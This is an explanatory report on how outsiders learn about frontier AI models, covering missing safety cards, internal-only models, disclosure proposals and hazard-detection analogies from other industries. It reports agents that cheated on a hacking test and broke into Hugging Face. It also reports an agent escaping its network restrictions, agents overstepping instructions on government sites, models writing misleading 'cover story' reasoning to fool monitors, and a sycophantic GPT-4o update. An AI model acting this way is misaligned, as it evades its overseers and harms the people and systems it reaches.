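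Independent organizations can build their own baselines by giving the same tests to many models. CAISI did this when it assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against earlier US and Chinese models. In August 2025, OpenAI published SecureBio's results for Grok 4 in its GPT-5 card, before Grok's developer, xAI, had published a card for the model. Grok 4 scored 51.7% on a molecular biology test, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5 and 32.4% for human experts.

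### Late and missing safety reports

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Short model card in mid-April | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | OpenAI planned none |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Model card dated August 20 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | None found for Pro | Still missing in March 2026 |
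| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Same-day card for Thinking only | None found for Pro |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | Same day, with some Pro results | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day | None |

The companies' reasons differed. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Google called its first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although it also promoted the model as its most capable yet (Fortune, 2025). When the card arrived, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it "meager documentation." He gave Fortune two possible explanations, which outsiders couldn't tell apart: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model.

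xAI gave Grok 4 no card at launch, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the contrast with Musk's own warnings about AI. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

OpenAI has published its recent cards promptly and extended them after launch. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, it added appendices on two related models and on "dots," a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. A company can therefore document a new system built on an existing model without writing a new card. But even a prompt card mostly contains the company's own measurements. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced Astra's figures when the model came out.

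Reports are much rarer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. With so many releases, most were probably not frontier models, so the 3.6% is a poor guide to how often the most capable Chinese models have a report.

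Companies outside China also have weak safety practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers, but even OpenAI had left gaps in its coverage of Pro.

### Testing under an alias

Companies sometimes let the public try a model before they acknowledge making it. On comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which hosted Ox Alpha, let software send requests to a model listed under a made-up name. In April 2025 OpenRouter offered two such models, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, which turned out to be early versions of GPT-4.1.

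When a provider offers an unnamed model through a site or gateway, outsiders get an early look at a new capability, often for free during the trial. But they don't know whose safety policies apply, and a researcher who gets dangerous help from the model can report it only to the site or gateway. The provider can withdraw the model at any time, and then nobody can repeat the test.

The version tested may also differ from the one the company later releases. In 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on Chatbot Arena, while the downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can make its released model look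 stronger than it is.

### Models inside other products

Integrations are harder to test than APIs because the tester controls less. An API customer can usually choose the model, write the system prompt and set the reasoning effort. In a finished product, the company makes those choices and may change them from one question to the next. When GPT-5 launched, for example, a router in ChatGPT decided which of several models should answer each message, and smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. A weak answer might therefore not have come from the strongest model. If a product refuses a request, the tester also can't easily tell whether the model, the system prompt or a separate filter was responsible.

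Testing a model through an API doesn't fully measure the products that use it. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already on in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so an API test without them would have underestimated what those products could do. An integration can also give the model access to files, email or a laboratory's software, which creates risks that testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

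### Permission to test

Contract terms could forbid benchmarking, and researchers also risk losing their accounts, because testing for dangerous abilities involves sending requests that look like misuse. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and threatened to cut off their access. A suspension can end a study halfway through, and the fear of being suspended may deter researchers from starting one.

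OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of alarming questions about viruses could be flagged, and would then be measuring a more restrained model than other customers get, perhaps without knowing it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, companies would also protect these researchers from account suspensions, for example by letting universities vet them and by offering a proper appeal. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a researcher and an attacker may send identical prompts. Independent vetting is meant to tell the two apart without leaving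 that decision to the company being tested.

US copyright law has not provided this protection. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. The next regular round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Companies have also set up narrower programs. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI launched a program that pays selected researchers to look for ways around its biology safeguards, and it invited security professionals to apply for versions with fewer restrictions. Participants get permission that ordinary customers lack, but OpenAI decides who takes part and which model they can test.

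## Models used only by staff or chosen partners

Every test described so far needs an endpoint to query or a product to buy. When only a company's own staff can use a model, outsiders have neither, so they can't measure what it can do or notice when it changes.

Restricting a model to staff or chosen partners also removes the reports of ordinary users, who try a public model on tasks its developer never thought of. Staff can partly make up for this by reporting problems they find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, and they ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The public learned of these failures only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

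Journalists can't try an internal model either, so they depend on leaks and anonymous sources. Rivals, who have a strong motive to publicize its weaknesses, can't test it. A restricted release gives a few outsiders access, but the company picks them. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to technology and cybersecurity companies it had chosen, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Such partners are better placed to judge a model's hacking skill than its knowledge of biological viruses.

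### Why companies use stronger models internally first

Staff can use a newly trained model for programming and research while other engineers prepare it for release. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of the code. A company that waited for the public release would lose weeks or months of this help.

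Other internal models are experiments that the company never intends to sell. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and data generation.

Internal models often have fewer safeguards, sometimes because staff are testing their full ability, and this can greatly change how they behave. After its models attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. A model's good behavior in a public product is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves inside the company.

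Company rules have also been looser for models still in development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needed sufficient safeguards before OpenAI could deploy it. OpenAI required safeguards during development only if the model reached the next level, "Critical." In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework.

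### How far ahead internal models are

The America First Policy Institute estimated the gap at about two months for early 2026. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who opposes developing the most powerful AI in secret, gave a range of three to nine months. Both are estimates rather than measurements. The institute explains why a gap exists but shows no calculation, and Kokotajlo's range was his judgment as a forecaster.

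The institute's one dated example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That four-month gap is twice the institute's own estimate and within Kokotajlo's range. But o3 was no longer secret during those months, so the example shows how long the public waited to use it.

The institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now often give a model to selected partners before they release it to everyone. The number of months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. If progress speeds up, a two-month lead in 2026 could mean a larger difference in ability than a four-month lead in 2024. And the gap can't be measured in months for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

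### How outsiders have learned of internal models

Companies sometimes reveal an internal model by announcing what it has done. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so these results are good evidence of mathematical ability, but they don't help outsiders judge whether the models can be trusted with a company's computer systems.

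Companies have also volunteered less flattering information. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were misaligned to varying degrees, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Axios reported the remark in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

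Mythos became known through a leak in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced it. By March 29, Axios was reporting that Anthropic had privately warned senior government officials that the model would make massive cyberattacks more likely that year, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The leak therefore gave the public at least nine days' notice, but no way to test the model. Anthropic had told the government about the danger directly, before it announced the model to the public.

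### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share open AI models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion before anyone told it who was responsible. The agents ran on OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a stronger model that existed only inside OpenAI did most of the damage.

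The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity during the same kind of hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline. Hacking tests resume on July 7. |
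| July 8 | The activity that leads to the attack begins. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it publicly and says it has informed law enforcement. It does not know which model was involved. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
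| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests. It sees no connection to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved. |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to July 9, probably because the agents were active for several days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

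The July 19 alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some earlier signs could have prompted a faster response. In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

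Hugging Face's statement of July 16 illustrates how hard it is to investigate a model that nobody outside its developer knows about. Hugging Face considered whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was using an open model without any. It did not mention the possibility that the attacker was an AI company's unreleased model.

OpenAI's description of that model also changed. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model." A week later, the company clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters because the US government's voluntary testing scheme covers models that a developer plans to give to outsiders. A prototype with no planned release could therefore be used without ever undergoing a government test.

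Outsiders struggled to learn more in the days after the disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table on July 23. OpenAI later published the technical report it had promised. It also asked two outside groups to assess how its models had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

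Victims can't be relied on to expose internal models. Hugging Face had its own AI-based system for detecting intrusions, but many organizations don't. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests that summer and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报.

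### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI caught its next publicly known incident much faster. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reported that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the public API kept working normally, so customers had no way to notice the incident or the pause.

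Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had halted development for the second time in three months. Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. As with Hugging Face, outsiders could observe the agents' activity on other people's systems, but only OpenAI could confirm whose agents they were.

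Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

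The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no test scores that an outsider could check. But the companies did not dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. If companies do stop releasing their best models, the public will be safer from misuse by customers but will lose its main way of learning what such models can do.

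### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for companies to answer. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining important computer systems. They include models that the public can also use, because customers can't see how much freedom a model has inside the company or who checks its work.

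| Category | What outsiders would learn | Cost to the company | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their benchmark scores, and their share of the computing used to run models internally | Reveals research strategy and may prompt rivals to speed up | Exact computing figures; links to public models, for a short time |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work experts review | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Details of specific projects and of the models' autonomy |
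| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor the models, and whether they have tried to defeat their own monitoring | Could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade the safeguards | Designs of monitoring systems and the weaknesses found in them |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to incidents | May expose weak procedures | Details of who has access, and of audits |

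The last column lists details that Charnock and colleagues would send to regulators or trusted evaluators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. For example, a company could tell the public that its models write training data and tell a regulator which future models will learn from it. A voter or journalist mostly needs to know that a company's internal models have pulled well ahead in hacking, while a regulator deciding whether to intervene needs the scores and the weaknesses of the safeguards.

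Some drawbacks remain even if only a regulator sees the answers. A company with poor safeguards may still fear the regulator's reaction. It may also avoid looking too closely at its own practices if it expects to have to publish what it finds. A company could also point to a rival's weaker procedures to argue that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, partly because California, New York and the EU already require some reporting on internal use. They did not estimate how much staff time and money the reports would take.

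For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company watch for in its models, and what will it do if it sees some?
- Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

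Unlike the others, the last of these concerns future models as well as current ones. If a model sabotages the code or data used to train its successor, and nobody checks the change, the successor may inherit the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this answer might have to stay private, since a low figure would show where a company's oversight is weakest.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, the 90-day deadline alone would be too slow, since a company could train a model, use it internally and release it between two reports. Whether outsiders hear about such a model before its release therefore depends largely on what counts as a significant change, which the proposal leaves to later work. The America First Policy Institute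 suggests monthly reports to government agencies, which would include benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to undisclosed models.

The scheme might not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI described the model as a prototype undergoing a test, and a model that staff are only testing isn't necessarily doing privileged work. A regulator could still have learned how OpenAI monitored its research systems from reports about the company's other internal models.

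A regulator also can't easily check a company's answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its models' risks, but they think its incentives to do so are weak because its written claims could later be used against it. That is some deterrent, but only if the truth comes out some other way.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

One such route is to let outsiders examine the internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' full reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one.

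Evaluators can test a company's safeguards as well as its models. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to unpublished versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The government testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. In each case, people outside the company could find the weaknesses without the public seeing them.

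These arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation. The four companies had to approve any private information that METR published, so readers can't tell whether a company held back something important. The assessment also goes out of date quickly. METR did its work in February and March 2026, while the prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July was still in training in May or later. For this reason, METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to model releases.

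In November 2026 OpenAI began a program that brings evaluators onto its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the first participants. The program's rules cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes between OpenAI and the evaluators, and when the evaluators can publish.

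## How hidden product hazards come to light

Evaluators with inside access can look for a hazard before it hurts anyone. Most outsiders learn of it later, after somebody connects accidents and complaints to a common cause. Quiet deployment can delay that connection, because people who don't know a product has changed are less likely to suspect the change. Few AI cases have firm dates, but investigators in other industries have documented several cases in detail.

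### A simple model of the delay

Suppose outsiders recognize a hazard once they have linked a certain number of reports to it. The average wait is then

days to recognition = reports needed ÷ (uses per day × hazard rate × chance of a report × chance that someone traces the report to its cause)

The hazard rate is the share of uses that go wrong. In an invented example, a product has 100,000 uses a day and a hazard rate of one in 50,000, so there are two incidents a day. If people report 5% of them, one report arrives every ten days. In this example, outsiders need five traced reports before they are convinced.

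If the company announced the change that caused the problem, people might trace half of the reports to it. A traced report would then arrive every 20 days, and people would recognize the problem after 100 days. If the company said nothing and people traced only 5% of the reports, a traced report would arrive every 200 days, and people would recognize the problem after 1,000 days.

The tenfold difference comes from the assumed 50% and 5%, so it is not evidence that announcements matter that much. The formula is more useful for working out what follows if they do. The waits it gives are averages, so an actual wait can be longer. For example, if reports arrive at random, the unannounced hazard has a 61% chance of producing no traced reports in its first 100 days (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61).

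Multiplying the wait by the number of incidents a day gives the number of incidents that happen before anyone recognizes the hazard:

incidents before recognition = reports needed ÷ (chance of a report × chance of tracing it)

In the illustration, that is 200 incidents with an announcement and 2,000 without. The formula no longer includes the number of uses, so a popular product's hazards come to light sooner, but after just as many incidents. Restricting a model to a few partners delays discovery without changing the number of incidents, unless the partners are better than ordinary users at reporting and tracing problems.

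### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars, mostly from the 2003 to 2007 model years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. The ignition switch turned so easily that a knock to the key could shut off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags might then fail to inflate in a crash. Insurance Journal (2014) reported 32 deaths linked to the defect by that November, and the count later rose.

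GM had fixed the switch years earlier without telling anyone who was investigating the crashes. In April 2006, an engineer named Raymond DeGiorgio approved a version that took more force to turn. It went into production sometime after June 26, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. DeGiorgio kept the old part number, which broke GM's own rules. New cars became safer, but older ones kept the weak switch, and GM's parts records didn't show that there were two versions.

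MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a GM investigator who noticed that the airbag failures stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether the switch had changed. It had, but when asked in 2009, DeGiorgio denied making a change. He later told investigators, including under oath, that he did not remember approving the change.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong, and his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) described the failures in detail. According to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014), he concluded that GM's staff would very probably have finished their investigation much faster if they had known of the redesign. This is the most direct evidence from any of these cases that an unannounced change delayed the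 discovery of a hazard. His conclusion rests on more than 350 interviews, but it is still one investigator's judgment of what would have happened.

Lance Cooper, a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash, hired an engineering consultant named Mark Hood, who discovered the change in the spring of 2013, seven years after DeGiorgio approved it. The Fiscal Times reported that the unchanged part number had made Hood's work harder too.

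Hood needed only one crash, rather than five traced reports, because a lawsuit funded a close examination of the part. The old switches were also still in millions of cars, so anyone could compare them with new ones. People studying AI often lack this advantage, because outsiders usually lose access to the old version of a closed model when the provider replaces it behind an API.

Reusing a part number is not necessarily a sign of deceit. The chief executive of Delphi, which made the switch, told Congress that carmakers had requested 120,000 engineering changes the previous year and that only 40% came with an updated part number (Amend, 2014, *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*). The other 72,000 or so kept an old number, and most of them were presumably harmless.

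GM was also slow to act on what it knew. Emails missing from Valukas's report show that the company ordered hundreds of thousands of replacement switches in December 2013, almost two months before the recall. Insurance Journal noted that the law gave carmakers five days to report a safety defect.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes that killed 346 people. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation in which they examined internal Boeing emails.

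On March 30, 2016, Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, farther at low speeds. A few hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

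Airlines began carrying passengers on the 737 MAX in May 2017. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the motor. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

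The report from the first flight left out the most useful fact. The captain could hardly have named MCAS, since most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of it. Not telling users about a system can therefore make their reports less informative as well as harder to trace.

The hazard was traced quickly after the crash. On November 7, nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive based on Boeing's analysis, which described how a bad sensor reading could repeatedly force the nose down. Neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin of the day before named MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information, and newspapers were writing about it within two days.

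The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from a draft of its directive. It later explained that a term missing from the pilots' manuals could confuse a crew in an emergency, when they needed to recognize that the stabilizer was moving and stop it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. She thought the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS, and that the directive should have required training.

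Publicity about MCAS did not prevent the second crash. Four months after Boeing told airlines about the system, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the planes on March 13, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

By then pilots knew that MCAS existed, but it was still largely undocumented, in the sense used for AI, and outsiders lacked an important test result. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly. Boeing's internal documents described the consequences of such a slow response as catastrophic, while FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of having shared this with the FAA.

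Telling a customer may not be enough either. A 2014 Boeing training presentation to Southwest Airlines included two slides on MCAS, but the committee found that the information did not reach Southwest's 737 MAX pilots. Boeing later removed MCAS from the documents it gave to airlines.

### The FDA's second database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions in a public database, MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for problems. But for about 20 years, the FDA also gave some manufacturers exemptions that let them send summaries of certain incidents to a separate database that the public could not see. MedTech Dive counted 108 exemptions and more than six million reports between 1997 and June 2019.

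Surgical staplers are a real example of how much this could distort what the public reports show. The public database held only 84 reports of harm from staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the other route, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. Someone watching only the public reports would have needed roughly 120 times as long to collect a given number of them as someone watching the hidden ones.

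Doctors had seen the problem but could not tell how common it was. After seeing a stapler malfunction, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. When he learned of the second database, he told KFF Health News that "it seemed like a cover-up."

Journalists exposed the database. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had already shown that breast implant makers were using summary reports, according to its article *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. In March 2019, KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, revealed that the program had taken in 1.1 million reports since 2016. Even a recent head of the FDA had not known about it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. In May,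 an advisory panel recommended stricter rules for staplers, and in June the FDA published the old reports.

The FDA had meant the program for "well-known and well-characterized events." *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) noted that the program excluded events in which a device may have contributed to a death, which manufacturers still had to report individually. The agency maintained that nearly all the summary data since 2017 were in the public database. But RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting* cited agency figures showing that the FDA had accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the program in the first nine months of 2018.

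Of the cases compared here, the FDA's database most closely resembles an arrangement in which AI companies report problems to a government but not to the public. The FDA had information all along that surgeons choosing a stapler lacked. Nobody seems to have estimated how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented. The case also does not show that the FDA missed a new hazard, since the program was supposed to cover hazards the agency already understood.

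### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. In 2018 it released a model within that software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although outsiders knew little about its accuracy.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarizes. Using the records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, they compared the model's scores with the patients' outcomes.

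Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model rated a patient with sepsis as riskier than one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

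Out of 1,000 such hospitalizations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would raise alerts in about 180, but only about 22 of those would involve sepsis. The other alerts would take up doctors' and nurses' time and might lead them to ignore later ones.

Epic's figures may have been correct. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Results also vary widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same version with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure. A hospital therefore couldn't know how well the model worked for its own patients without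 testing it there.

The delay model fits this case poorly because the chance of a report was close to zero. Doctors notice false alarms, but when a patient develops sepsis without a warning, it looks like an ordinary difficult case. Adding more users would not have fixed that. The Michigan team found the problem because its own hospital was a customer and kept the records, so the team could compare every score with the patient's outcome.

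Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site, but at the threshold they used, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The study appeared in February 2026, about four years after the new version's release, and the researchers knew of no earlier outside test of it at several health systems. Hospitals had therefore again adopted a model well before independent researchers published a broad check of it.

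### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI noticed a problem with an unannounced update much faster in April 2025. It began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

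By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle. It acknowledged that its release notes contained too little information about them.

OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. None of the tests a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. The problem arose partly because the training had rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people often like being flattered. The ratings could therefore have hidden the hazard from OpenAI even while other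 users complained about it.

Public complaints drew attention to ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had praised delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked those who had spoken up and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

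With so many users, people can recognize a problem quickly even if very few report it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ChatGPT answered 100 million messages a day and one answer in 100 was noticeably fawning. If people complained about one in 10,000 of those answers and traced 5% of the complaints to the update, they would trace five complaints a day, enough to reach the threshold used earlier in one day.

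The hazard was also unusually easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations and began for everyone within about a day, so users could compare the new answers with those of the week before. They might well have missed a more gradual version of the same change. A change in tone is also easier to see than its effects. If flattery leads some people to depend on a chatbot or develop a delusion, the harm may take months to appear, and by then the people around them may not connect it with an update.

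Other AI failures have taken longer to recognize. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 lasted for weeks, perhaps because users find it harder to tell a somewhat worse answer from bad luck. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, 12 days passed from the start of the agents' activity until OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible.

### How far the comparison goes

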